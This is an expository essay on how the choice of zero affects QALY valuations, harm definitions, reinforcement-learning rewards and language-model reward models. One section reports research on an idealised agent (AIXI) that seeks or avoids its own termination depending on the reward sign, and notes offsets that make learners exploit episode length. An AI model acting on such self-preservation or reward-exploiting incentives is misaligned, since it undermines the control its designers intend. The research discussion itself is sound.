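The sign also affects her attitude to risk if we don't assume she is risk-neutral. Suppose that in good health she prefers five certain years to an even chance of ten years or immediate death. If the same utility curve for length of life applies to every health state, as it does in Miyamoto and colleagues' more general model, then in a state worse than death she prefers the gamble, because multiplying the curve by a negative number turns it upside down.

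Some people's preferences don't fit either version. Researchers have described a "maximum endurable time" for certain states, where people want to live in the state for a while but not beyond some point. For them, the total value of living in the state rises with time and then falls, so no single sign describes the state.

### Is death a natural zero?

Many authors who set death at zero call it a convention, but some have argued that zero is the only acceptable value. Schneider (2020), in *Setting Dead at Zero*, answers four of their arguments.

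Roudijk and colleagues (2018) argued that QALYs need a ratio scale, with death as its natural zero. In Schneider's version of their example, Alice is indifferent between two lives. One has ten years in full health and ten in health valued at 0.7, and the other has fifteen years in full health and five in health valued at 0.4. Both come to 17 QALYs. When Roudijk and colleagues added 2 to the length of each period, the totals became 20.4 and 19.8, so Alice no longer seemed indifferent. Schneider replies that they left out a period of zero length in each life. Alice spends no time at 0.4 in the first life and none at 0.7 in the second, and these periods must also grow from 0 to 2. With them included, both lives total 21.2.

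His arithmetic is right, and it removes their reason for rejecting an interval scale. His reply to the claim that death is a *natural* zero is weaker. He says death is more like zero Celsius than zero Kelvin, because some states fall below it. But a natural zero can have values below it, as zero electric charge does.

Roudijk and colleagues also tried to derive the value of death from the zero-condition. They reasoned that spending no time in a state and then dying must be as good as being dead for some length of time, so being dead must have a value of zero. Schneider objects that these are two descriptions of the same thing, so nobody can reveal a preference by choosing between them.

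Michael Drummond and colleagues make a more practical argument in a textbook. If being dead had any value other than zero, each death would add that value every year forever, and the totals would become infinite. Schneider points out that economists only compare treatments. Everyone dies eventually whichever treatment they get, so the endless years of being dead cancel out. Another value is therefore possible, although zero makes the calculations much simpler.

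The remaining argument is that the dead experience nothing, so zero is the only plausible value for being dead. Schneider replies that health values measure what people prefer rather than what they experience. People also disagree about death. One participant in a valuation study said that, on a scale from 0 to 100, death could be 100 for "dead in heaven" or 0 for "dead in hell". Broome makes a related point against Epicurus, who argued that death can't be bad for us because we feel nothing when dead. For Broome, death is bad only in that it is worse than staying alive, so its badness doesn't require a negative experience.

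The choice of zero matters most when economists average different people's answers, because they assume that the distance from death to full health is the same for everyone. Suppose Ann gives two health states 0.75 and 0.60, while Ben gives them 0.50 and 0.60. The averages are 0.625 and 0.60, so the first state ranks higher. Now suppose zero is instead the worst possible health state, which Ann originally valued at -1 and Ben at 0. Ann's values become 0.875 and 0.80, Ben's don't change, and the averages become 0.6875 and 0.70, so the second state ranks higher. The ranking reverses because keeping full health at 1 requires shrinking Ann's scale by half, which halves the weight of her opinion about the two states. Adding a constant to her values without rescaling them would not have changed the ranking.

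The same arithmetic applies when the number of people varies instead of the number of years. If we add up everyone's wellbeing, one more person with a lifetime level of 2 improves the total when the neutral level is 0, but makes it worse when the neutral level is 3. According to *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, Broome's later book *Weighing Lives* holds that the neutral level is vague and positive. Bykvist (2007) argues that it should be the level at which a life is neutral for the person living it. He accepts the implication, known as the repugnant conclusion, that enough lives barely above neutral are better than a smaller number of excellent ones. He thinks a positive level risks the worse "sadistic conclusion" that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding a larger number of people with mildly good ones.

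### Harm and the default

Broome judges an event by comparing it with what would otherwise have happened. He imagines someone who wins a lottery but, because of a computer glitch, never hears about it or gets the prize. The glitch is bad for her, although it leaves her exactly as well off as she was before. Under the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which uses a similar test, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it.

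The test is sometimes too strict. In an example from the harm literature, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the test counts Batman's decision as a harm, but it sounds odd to say that Batman harmed him. The test can also be too lenient. Suppose Batman has a fatal heart attack, and a moment later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him anyway. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so by this test it did him no harm.

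Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with both problems by adding a default utility to a formal model of what causes what. They want a definition precise enough for cases in which a self-driving car or another autonomous system injures someone. On their definition, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The person's outcome has a lower utility than the default.
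- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default explains the golf clubs case. Robin had no reason to expect clubs, so the default is not having them, and he is no worse off than that. The causal model explains the heart attack case. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that it didn't kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

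The same act, with the same utilities, can count as harm under one default and not under another. Suppose Batman decides not to tip a waiter, whose utility is 0.6 with a tip and 0.5 without one. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, it is reasonable to set the default at 0.6, so Batman has harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is 0.5, so he has not.

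Beckers and colleagues use utilities from 0 to 1, so even a harmful outcome never has a negative utility. Harm depends instead on whether the outcome's utility is below the default. In their example, an American waiter's utility is 0.6 with a tip and 0.5 without one, and the default is 0.6, so going without a tip harms him. If we subtract 1 from everything, the utilities become -0.4 and -0.5 and the default becomes -0.4, and he is still harmed. But if we add 0.2 to the outcomes and not to the default, going without a tip has a utility of 0.7, which is above the default, and no longer counts as harm.

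Even an outcome below the default isn't necessarily a harm. Some diseases allow only a temporary cure. A patient who gets one through surgery is still below the default of being alive and healthy, but it would be strange to say the surgery harmed her. So Beckers and colleagues also require that some alternative would have led to a better outcome, in the causal sense they define.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm an action does relative to a default action instead of a default utility. They consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Out of 100 patients, treatment 1 cures 60 and has no effect on the other 40, of whom 20 recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20. Both leave 80 survivors, so someone who maximises expected survival is indifferent between them. But 10 of the 20 patients whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered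 without treatment. With "no treatment" as the default action, the expected harm is 0.1 for treatment 2 and 0 for treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals its expected utility minus the default action's. This difference is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 - 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 - 0.1 for treatment 2). A doctor who wants to avoid harm can subtract an extra penalty for it from the expected utility. If the penalty equals the harm, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Adding a constant to the utility of every outcome doesn't change the harm, because harm depends only on the difference in utility between what happened and what would have happened under the default action.

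The choice of default action does affect the harm. If treatment 2 were the default, its harm would be zero, because it would be compared with itself. Beckers and colleagues object to this feature. In their example, a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor has accidentally but clearly harmed the patient. Yet prescribing the drug was the obvious default action, so the harm would be counted as zero. A default utility avoids this problem, because the patient's utility can fall below it even when the doctor takes the default action. Someone still has to choose the default utility, and Beckers and colleagues give no general method for doing so. They expect reasonable people to disagree, for example about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life.

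In the main example given by Beckers and colleagues, both options are harmful. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead, too late for its driver, Bob, to take over. It can hit the stationary car, which would injure him badly (a utility of 0), or steer into the safety fence, which would injure him less (0.5). It chooses the fence. If the default is that Bob is uninjured (1), the car has harmed him. Beckers and colleagues call a harm "strict" only if the alternative would not have turned out even worse, so this harm isn't strict, and the manufacturer can use that to justify the manoeuvre. Bob may reply that the car could also have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If he is right, there was a better alternative, and the harm was strict. On Jeffrey's scale, however, if Bob thought the fence and the collision were equally likely and nothing else was possible, he would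 give the fence a positive utility, +0.25.

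## Adding a constant to every reward in a task that can end early

In reinforcement learning, a learner in effect collects a reward of 0 at every step after an episode ends. Designers often don't notice that they have set this zero, which stays fixed when they add a constant to every reward. Adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, because the learner never reaches those steps, but it can make the best policy the worst in a task that the learner can cut short or prolong.

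### A task that never ends

Suppose a program controls the heating in a greenhouse, day and night, for as long as anyone can foresee. Researchers call this a continuing task. If we add a constant c to each reward, the discounted return G becomes

$$(R_1 + c) + \gamma (R_2 + c) + \gamma^2 (R_3 + c) + \dots = G + c\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$$

Call the sum in the last brackets S. Multiplying S by the discount factor γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S - 1. This means that S = 1/(1 - γ), as long as γ is less than 1, and the new return is

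$$G' = G + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and c = 5, adding c to every reward raises every return by c/(1 - γ) = 50. This amount doesn't depend on the policy or the state of the greenhouse, so the value of every policy, meaning its expected return, rises by 50 from every starting point. If a careful policy has a value of -30 and a careless one -42, the shift makes them 20 and 8, and the careful policy is still ahead by 12.

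Without discounting, an endless sum of rewards usually grows without limit, so researchers compare policies by their average reward per step. Adding c raises every policy's average by c, so their ranking again stays the same. As with the engineer's utilities for floods, having negative values doesn't affect which option is best.

### A task that the learner can end

An episode of T steps collects the constant only T times. To find the total, we can take the endless series and remove everything after step T, which is γ^T times the whole series. This leaves

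$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

Without discounting, adding a constant c to every reward adds cT to the return of an episode that lasts T steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and c = 5, it adds 5 to the return of a one-step episode, 32.6 to that of a ten-step episode and 50 to that of an episode that never ends.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best only if some policies lead to longer episodes than others. It therefore makes no difference when every episode has the same length, as in a task that always stops after 50 steps or one where a language model's whole answer counts as a single action.

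For example, suppose a robot stands next to an exit. It can leave at once, which ends the episode after one step with a reward of -1. Or it can walk ten steps to a goal, with a reward of +1 on arrival and 0 for each of the nine steps before that. There is no discounting, so the returns are -1 and +1. After we add c to every reward, they are -1 + c and 1 + 10c. The goal is the better choice if

$$1 + 10c > -1 + c, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad c > -\tfrac{2}{9}$$

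The robot could also wander around and reach the goal later, for example at step 100.

| Constant added to each reward | Leave at once | Goal at step 10 | Goal at step 100 | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.3 | -1.3 | -2 | -29 | leave |
| -0.2 | -1.2 | -1 | -19 | goal at step 10 |
| 0 | -1 | 1 | 1 | goal, at either time |
| +0.1 | -0.9 | 2 | 11 | goal at step 100 |

At a reward of -0.3 per step, the penalties for walking to the goal add up to more than the goal's reward, so the best policy is to leave. At -0.2, the robot should walk straight to the goal, even though its return is -1, the same as leaving would have earned before the shift. At +0.1, no policy is best, because the robot can always earn another 0.1 by arriving one step later, and wandering forever earns an unlimited return.

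Discounting limits that return, but a large enough constant c still makes wandering the best policy. When the robot reaches the goal, it collects 1 and gives up c at every later step. With γ = 0.9, those later rewards are worth 9c at the moment of arrival, so wandering forever is better than reaching the goal if c is more than 1/9. With γ = 0.99, they are worth 99c, so c only has to be more than 1/99.

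In the golf task from earlier, each stroke earns -1 until the ball is in the hole. Adding 1 makes every stroke worth 0, so a hole in one is no better than taking forty strokes. Adding 2 instead makes every stroke worth +1, so a hole in one has the lowest possible return and the learner does best by never putting the ball in the hole.

### What the end of an episode is worth

The constant changed the robot's best policy because we added it only to the steps before the episode ended. If we compare both routes over the same ten steps and add c to every step, even after the robot has left, leaving is worth -1 + 10c and reaching the goal is worth 1 + 10c. The goal is ahead by 2 whatever c is. Similarly, the ranking of five and ten years of illness changed because the years alive went up in value and the years dead did not.

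With discounting, we don't need to choose a number of steps. We can treat the end of an episode as a state that the learner never leaves and that gives a reward of 0 at every step. Adding c to that reward too fixes the problem and gives the state a value of c/(1 - γ). The table shows the effect for the robot with γ = 0.9 and c = 0.2. The goal's original return is only 0.39 because the robot receives its reward at the tenth step.

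| Rewards (γ = 0.9) | Leave at once | Goal at step 10 | Wander forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | -1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Add 0.2 until the episode ends | -0.8 | 1.69 | 2 |
| Add 0.2 at every step, including those after the end | 1 | 2.39 | 2 |

In the middle row, wandering has the highest return. In the last row, every return is 2 higher than in the original, and the goal has the highest return again.

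The sign of a return is therefore informative when the learner can stop. If stopping has a value of 0 and the expected return from continuing is negative, then stopping is better under the designer's rewards. But 0 is only the default value of stopping. A designer who thinks a robot should finish its work can keep the negative rewards and add a large penalty for ending an episode with the work unfinished.

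### An agent that can die

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found the same dependence on zero in AIXI, a theoretical learner that can learn any computable environment. AIXI gives some weight to every environment in a very broad class, and more to simpler ones, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but researchers use it to study what very capable learners would do.

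At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The probabilities that its model gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, because the model includes so many candidate environments and no general method can tell which programs will go on producing output. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, meaning that no further percept arrives and the agent can't act again. For example, if the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3% chance of dying at that step.

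A second definition treats death as a state that the agent can't leave and in which it receives the same percept forever. If the reward in that state is 0, each policy has the same value under this definition as under the first. An agent that receives nothing after death therefore behaves as if its reward after death were 0, although its designer never specified that reward.

Two of their theorems show the consequences for an agent that already knows its environment, assuming the agent always has at least one action whose value isn't zero.

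- If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once.
- If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

For example, suppose the agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best life available to it gives a reward of 0.2 per step. Death gives 0, so the agent prefers to live. If we subtract 1 from every reward and change nothing else, the same life gives -0.8 per step and death still gives 0, so the agent chooses death. If some rewards are positive and others negative, the choice depends on whether the agent's expected future return is above or below 0.

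Martin and colleagues call this result surprising because in the usual setting, where the probabilities add up to 1, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank. To keep the constant from affecting the agent's behaviour, a designer would have to include the death state explicitly in the model and add the constant to its reward too.

They tentatively suggest that designers could use this effect as a safety measure. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself as soon as it was able to, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk, and that it would be hard to give it a relatively safe way to shut itself down. The theorem covers only actions that bring certain and immediate death, so it doesn't show what the agent would do to people or other systems while trying to make such an action available.

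AIXI doesn't know its environment, and this affects how much weight the zero has. Suppose an action kills with probability 1/2, and AIXI takes it ten times and survives. Under the hypothesis with the true risk, the probability of surviving was 1/1,024. Under a hypothesis that is identical except that nothing kills, it was 1. The weight of the risky hypothesis relative to the safe one is now 1,024 times smaller than before. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the risky hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from that.

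The general theorem is that AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying tends to 0 along the actions it takes, even if the true probability doesn't. Death enters AIXI's calculation only through this estimate, so as the estimate shrinks, the implicit reward of zero for death matters less, and the agent's expected future along that path becomes more like a task that never ends.

The estimate needn't shrink for actions that AIXI avoids. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An AIXI that never jumps gets no evidence that jumping is safe, because the hypothesis that jumping is risky and the hypothesis that it is safe make the same predictions until it jumps.

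### Robots that survive too well

This problem came up in practice in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, called the discriminator, learns to estimate the probability D that a move is the expert's rather than the learner's. The learner's reward depends on D. In 2018, Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out that common formulas for this reward have a fixed sign, and that the sign affects how long the learner tries to keep an episode going.

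One reward formula is -log(1 - D), which is always positive. A clumsy move with D = 0.1 earns about 0.11, and a move that the discriminator can't classify (D = 0.5) earns 0.69. Suppose the expert completes a task in ten moves. A learner that copies these moves well enough to keep D at 0.5 collects 6.9, but a learner that fumbles for 100 moves with D = 0.1 collects 10.5. This bias toward longer episodes is called survival bias. It can go unnoticed when the task is to keep walking, because longer episodes are better in that task.

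Another formula is log D, which is always negative. The ten good moves now earn a total of −6.9, while a single clumsy move that ends the episode earns −2.3, so the learner does better by falling over at once. The two formulas differ by more than a constant, but both give a higher reward to a move that looks more like the expert's, and they still favour opposite behaviour when the learner can choose the length of the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of leaving it at 0.

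Changing what follows the end of an episode, while leaving the other rewards alone, also shows the effect of the zero. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) did this in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, using simulated robots that earn rewards for moving forward. In the episodic version, the learner counted rewards only until the robot fell and the simulator put it back at the start. In the continuing version, a fall carried a penalty of 10, and the learner also counted the rewards after the restart.

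They then ran both kinds of learned policy for 10,000 steps under the continuing rules. With a learning algorithm called SAC, the humanoid robot trained on the episodic version needed an average of 1.4 restarts and received a reward of 6.16 per step. The one trained on the continuing version needed 163.5 restarts and received 8.01 per step. Most other combinations of robot and algorithm also received more reward after training on the continuing version, usually with more falls.

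The humanoid earned positive rewards on average, so in the episodic version a fall meant losing all the reward that would have followed, which made the learner cautious. In the continuing version it lost only 10 and could start earning again, so a faster, riskier gait was worthwhile. How much falling was worth risking depended on the value the designers gave to what came after a fall.

### Subtracting the average reward

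Adding a constant to every reward in a continuing task leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can make that policy much harder to learn. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. In its simplest example, three states, A, B and C, follow one another in a loop. Moving from A to B earns 3 and the other two moves earn 0, so the average is 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the values of A, B and C are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After centering, they are 1.01, -1.01 and -0.01.

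State B is no worse than before, but its value is now negative because centering moved the zero to the average and B is the state furthest from the next reward of 3. The original values consist mostly of a constant 100, which is the average reward divided by 1 - γ. A learner that estimates each state's value separately has to learn this constant for every state, and small errors in it can hide the differences that matter for choosing actions.

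Naik and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a method that estimates the return of each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In one task, the program accepted or rejected jobs waiting for a set of servers. It received a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for accepting a job, depending on the job's priority, and 0 for rejecting one. The table gives the typical size of the learned values.

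| Method | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 4.78 | 26.57 | 267.91 | 1,434.47 |
| Q-learning with centering | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

They also created five versions of the task by adding -8, -4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. The best policy is the same in all five, but ordinary Q-learning learned at very different rates across them. Q-learning with centering performed similarly in all of them.

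Wan and colleagues found a larger effect when they added 100 to every reward in 15 continuing robot tasks. They trained four standard algorithms on each task, with ten runs of 3 million steps, and measured how much more reward each final policy earned than random behaviour, after subtracting the extra 100. Adding 100 reduced this lead in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, though not every change was statistically significant. TD3 lost 96% of its lead on a running robot, and in several combinations the learned policy was worse than random.

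Subtracting 100, which pushed the rewards far below zero instead of far above it, had similar results, so the sign of the rewards probably wasn't responsible. The size of the offset is a better explanation. With γ = 0.99, adding 100 to every reward adds 10,000 to every value, so a 0.1% error in an estimate is an error of 10, about as much as these robots earned in one to three steps. Wan and colleagues report that centering removed the harm from the offset.

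All these results are for continuing tasks. Naik and colleagues warn against using their method when episodes end. In their example, a learner moves through a grid, and each step gives a reward of -1 until it reaches a goal. Centering subtracts the average reward, which is -1, so every reward becomes 0 and all policies are equally good, including those that never reach the goal. Subtracting a baseline in policy-gradient training is different because it doesn't change the rewards that define the task.

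In *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) adapted centering to tasks that end. If the learner subtracts b from each reward, it also gives the state after the task ends a value of -b/(1 - γ), the total of all the subtractions that would have followed. This is the repair from the robot example, with b subtracted instead of c added.

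In the grid where each step has a reward of -1, their method with b = -1 and γ = 0.9 changes the reward for each step to 0 and gives the end a value of 10. The return of a route of T steps changes from 10 × 0.9^T - 10 to 10 × 0.9^T. On a grid of ten by ten squares, the shortest route between opposite corners takes 18 steps, and its return goes from -8.5 to 1.5. The return of a 30-step detour goes from -9.6 to 0.4. All the returns change from negative to positive, and the shorter route's return is still higher by the same amount.

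This version doesn't work without discounting, because it would require dividing by zero. De Asis and colleagues therefore give another, which subtracts (1 - γ)b at ordinary steps and b at the last one. When γ = 1, it subtracts nothing at ordinary steps, so every completed episode loses b once, however long it was. For the robot at the exit, subtracting 5 lowers the return for leaving from -1 to -6 and the return for reaching the goal from 1 to -4. But if the robot wanders forever, it never reaches a last step, so its return stays at 0, which is now the highest of the three. The method therefore needs every episode to end eventually, as De Asis and colleagues assume when they prove that their learner converges.

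In experiments on a ten-by-ten grid, with 100 runs for each method, their version of Q-learning completed episodes at a clearly higher rate than ordinary Q-learning when each step gave a reward of −1. When the only reward was +1 at the goal, the two performed about the same. They also tested centering on five simplified Atari games, where it helped in four, and on five simulated robots, where it clearly helped two and made none worse.

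Centering did no worse than ordinary learning, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. De Asis and colleagues tuned the speed at which the learner adjusts b and reported the best setting for each method. At a speed of zero, centering is the same as ordinary learning, so, as they point out, a well-tuned version should never do worse. The gains are more informative, and they show that centering can help in tasks that end, provided the final state is included.

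### Shifts that change exploration

A constant can also affect which actions a learner tries during training. Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and each press is a complete episode. The left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 2. The program starts with an estimate of 0 for both, always presses the button with the higher estimate, and presses left first. Its estimate for the left button rises towards 1 while its estimate for the right stays at 0, so it never presses the right button.

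Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them -2 and -1. After a few presses of the left button, its estimate falls below 0 and the untried right button looks better, so the program presses that one. The estimates settle at about -2 and -1, and the program ends up choosing the better button. The shift changes only how the real rewards compare with the starting estimates. The same button is still better, and every episode still lasts one step.

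The negative rewards encouraged exploration because they were below the starting estimates, so their sign mattered only because those estimates were 0. Leaving the rewards at 1 and 2 and starting both estimates at 3 would have had the same effect. But starting both estimates at -10 would have cancelled the benefit of subtracting 3, because even a reward of -2 would then have been better than expected.

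*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to neural networks, whose estimates usually start near 0. A negative shift encourages exploration by making untried actions look attractive, while a positive shift makes them look poor, so the learner stays close to what it has already tried.

Staying close to familiar actions can be useful when a program learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. Sun and colleagues found that adding a positive constant to every reward improved learning in this setting, and that adding a negative one made it worse. They usually added 8, but the best amount varied. Adding 1 worked better than 8 for one set of data from a hopping robot, and adding 50 worked better than 8 for a walking robot. They say they have no theory for choosing the constant.

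For programs that could experiment, they tested subtracting 0.5 from every reward on a simulated car that has to get up a hill and on four navigation tasks, and it helped. They also tried a well-known method that encourages exploration by adding a bonus to the reward in unfamiliar situations. With this kind of learner, the bonus made performance worse. Everything is unfamiliar at the start of training, so the bonus is positive everywhere and acts as a positive shift. The bonus helped once they subtracted a constant from it so that it was never above 0.

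The paper's derivation uses the formula for a continuing task, in which every value changes by c/(1 - γ). But one of its examples is a maze that ends at a goal, where the formula with T applies. A negative constant there lowers the rewards relative to the starting estimates and also penalizes the learner for every step it takes to finish. Both effects help the learner reach the goal, so a good result doesn't show how much each contributed.

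The two effects are also hard to separate in a later study. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained a program to adjust a genetic algorithm while it ran. The genetic algorithm searched for a hidden string of bits by creating batches of modified guesses, and the program chose the batch size at each step. The program's reward was the number of additional bits the algorithm got right minus the number of guesses it evaluated. An episode ended when the algorithm found the string or ran out of time.

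They added constants between -5 and +5 to the reward. The table shows the average number of guesses needed, divided by the length of the string, so lower is better. The last row is for a rule mathematicians had derived for choosing the batch size.

| Reward or rule | 50 bits | 100 bits | 200 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| Add 3 | 5.66 | 6.81 | 7.89 | 8.61 |
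| Subtract 3 | 5.05 | 5.42 | 5.98 | 6.48 |
| Mathematical rule | 5.48 | 5.93 | 6.24 | 6.30 |

Every positive shift Nguyen and colleagues tried failed to produce a good policy for strings longer than 50 bits, while negative shifts improved on the original reward at all four lengths. At 300 bits the original reward did as badly as the positive shifts, so we can't attribute the failure there to the shifts. The researchers explain the pattern by exploration, saying that the program kept settling on the smallest batch size with the original reward and that the negative shifts led it to try others.

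But the constant may also have changed the task, because the number of steps in an episode depends on the batch sizes. A step with the smallest batch uses about two guesses, so its reward is about -2 plus any improvement. Adding 3 makes that reward positive, so the program can collect more reward by taking many small steps. Subtracting 3 lowers it to about -5, which favours larger batches and fewer steps. This can't fully explain the results, since adding 1 did just as badly as adding 3 but leaves the reward for a small step at about -1.

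The experiments without discounting also suggest that exploration is only part of the explanation. At 300 bits, the original reward produced a much better policy with γ = 1 than with γ = 0.99, scoring 6.03 instead of 8.62. Nguyen and colleagues also developed a negative shift whose size adapts to the rewards the program receives. It improved the scores at all four lengths when γ was 0.99, but made them slightly worse at all four when γ was 1.

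Encouraging exploration does not easily explain, on its own, why the negative shift stops helping without discounting, but a change in the task would. When γ = 1, the original return is the total improvement minus the total number of guesses. Among runs that find the string, this return is highest for those that use the fewest guesses, which is what the designers wanted. Subtracting a constant at each step also penalises the number of steps, so the program no longer minimises guesses alone.

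## Reward models trained on comparisons, and a cost model with a line between harmful and harmless

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers of language models often train a second network, the reward model, to imitate human judgments. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports that people struggled to score answers consistently, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks. Many reward models therefore learn from people's choices between answers, and these choices don't determine where zero is on the reward scale.

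### The free constant

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that judges will prefer one to the other. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. If the four answers about poisoning a dog have scores of -10, -9, -8 and -7, the model predicts that judges will prefer the vague hint (-7) to the complete recipe (-10) 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of -log σ(r(winner) - r(loser)).

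Adding a constant c to both scores doesn't change the prediction, since (r(A) + c) - (r(B) + c) = r(A) - r(B). Scores of 90 to 93 therefore give the same predictions as scores of -10 to -7, and no amount of comparison data could distinguish them. Unlike the unit of utility, the unit of these scores is not arbitrary, because doubling every score would turn a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raise the predicted probability that the higher-scoring option is preferred from 73% to 88%.

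The constant can differ between prompts, because judges normally compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose someone else asks for a soup recipe, and the reward model gives two pleasant recipes scores of 1 and -3. The -3 means that judges would nearly always choose the other soup. It doesn't mean that the soup is harmful, and the fact that -3 is higher than -7 doesn't show that the soup is better than the poisoning hint. Adding 50 to the scores for the poisoning prompt alone would reverse that order without changing any predictions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore advises developers to add a separate calibration step if they want to use such scores to block unsafe answers.

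In practice, score differences between prompts carry some information about the quality of the answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, took 378 prompts with four answers each, rated by people for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled all the answers and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. Across six reward models, the kept answers had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Then they subtracted from each score the average score of some other answers to the same prompt. This preserved the ranking within every prompt, but the average rating of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33.

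So the constants that cancel in the formula contained some information about quality. Three of the six models had learned from ratings, which do constrain these constants, but the two largest losses were for models that had learned from comparisons. A likely reason is that a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so the constants can't vary freely from one prompt to another. Still, a model that ranks answers to one prompt well may not give comparable scores across prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models themselves, the version with no target for a prompt's average score ranked answers within a prompt best, but it selected worse answers from the pool than the version with correct targets.

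Judges could also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this. Enough comparisons between answers about soup and hints about poisoning would put both sets of scores on one scale, but adding the same constant to every score would still leave the predicted preferences unchanged.

### Zeros that developers choose

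Developers can choose which score counts as zero. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that the original language model's answers had an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI instead shifted the scores so that answers written by people averaged 0. If people write better answers than the original model, the same answer could be positive on the first scale and negative on the second. Neither zero separates harmful answers from harmless ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends another way to set the zero, "reward centering", which means subtracting a running average of the scores.

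A zero can also come from a technical detail. In two of their three rounds of training, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a small penalty on the square of every score, to make training more stable. Suppose two answers differ by a gap g and have a midpoint m. Their squared scores add up to

$$\left(m + \tfrac{g}{2}\right)^2 + \left(m - \tfrac{g}{2}\right)^2 = 2m^2 + \tfrac{g^2}{2}$$

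This is smallest when m = 0. To the extent that the network can adjust the scores for each prompt separately, the penalty therefore puts zero halfway between the two answers' scores. The milder of two poisoning recipes then gets a positive score, while a harmless soup recipe gets a negative one if it is compared with a less dull soup.

These choices matter less if the training method removes the constant. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that group normalization does this.

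### When judges reject both answers

Some judges provide information about where zero should be. Visitors to Chatbot Arena see answers from two anonymous models and can vote for either, declare a tie or press a button for "both are bad". Choosing an answer or declaring a tie only shows how the two compare, while pressing "both are bad" shows that the visitor considers neither one good.

The information disappears if the vote counts as a tie. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a system for rating AI agents, does this deliberately. It stores "both unacceptable" as a separate label, but in the rating each agent gets half a win, on the grounds that the judge expressed no preference. If d is the gap between the two scores, half a win each contributes

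$$-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(d) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-d)$$

to the loss, which is lowest at d = 0. The vote therefore pulls the two scores together, exactly as it would if both answers were superb. That is more than expressing no preference. A judge can reject both a lethal recipe and a slightly less lethal one without thinking them equally bad, and leaving the vote out would avoid treating them as equal.

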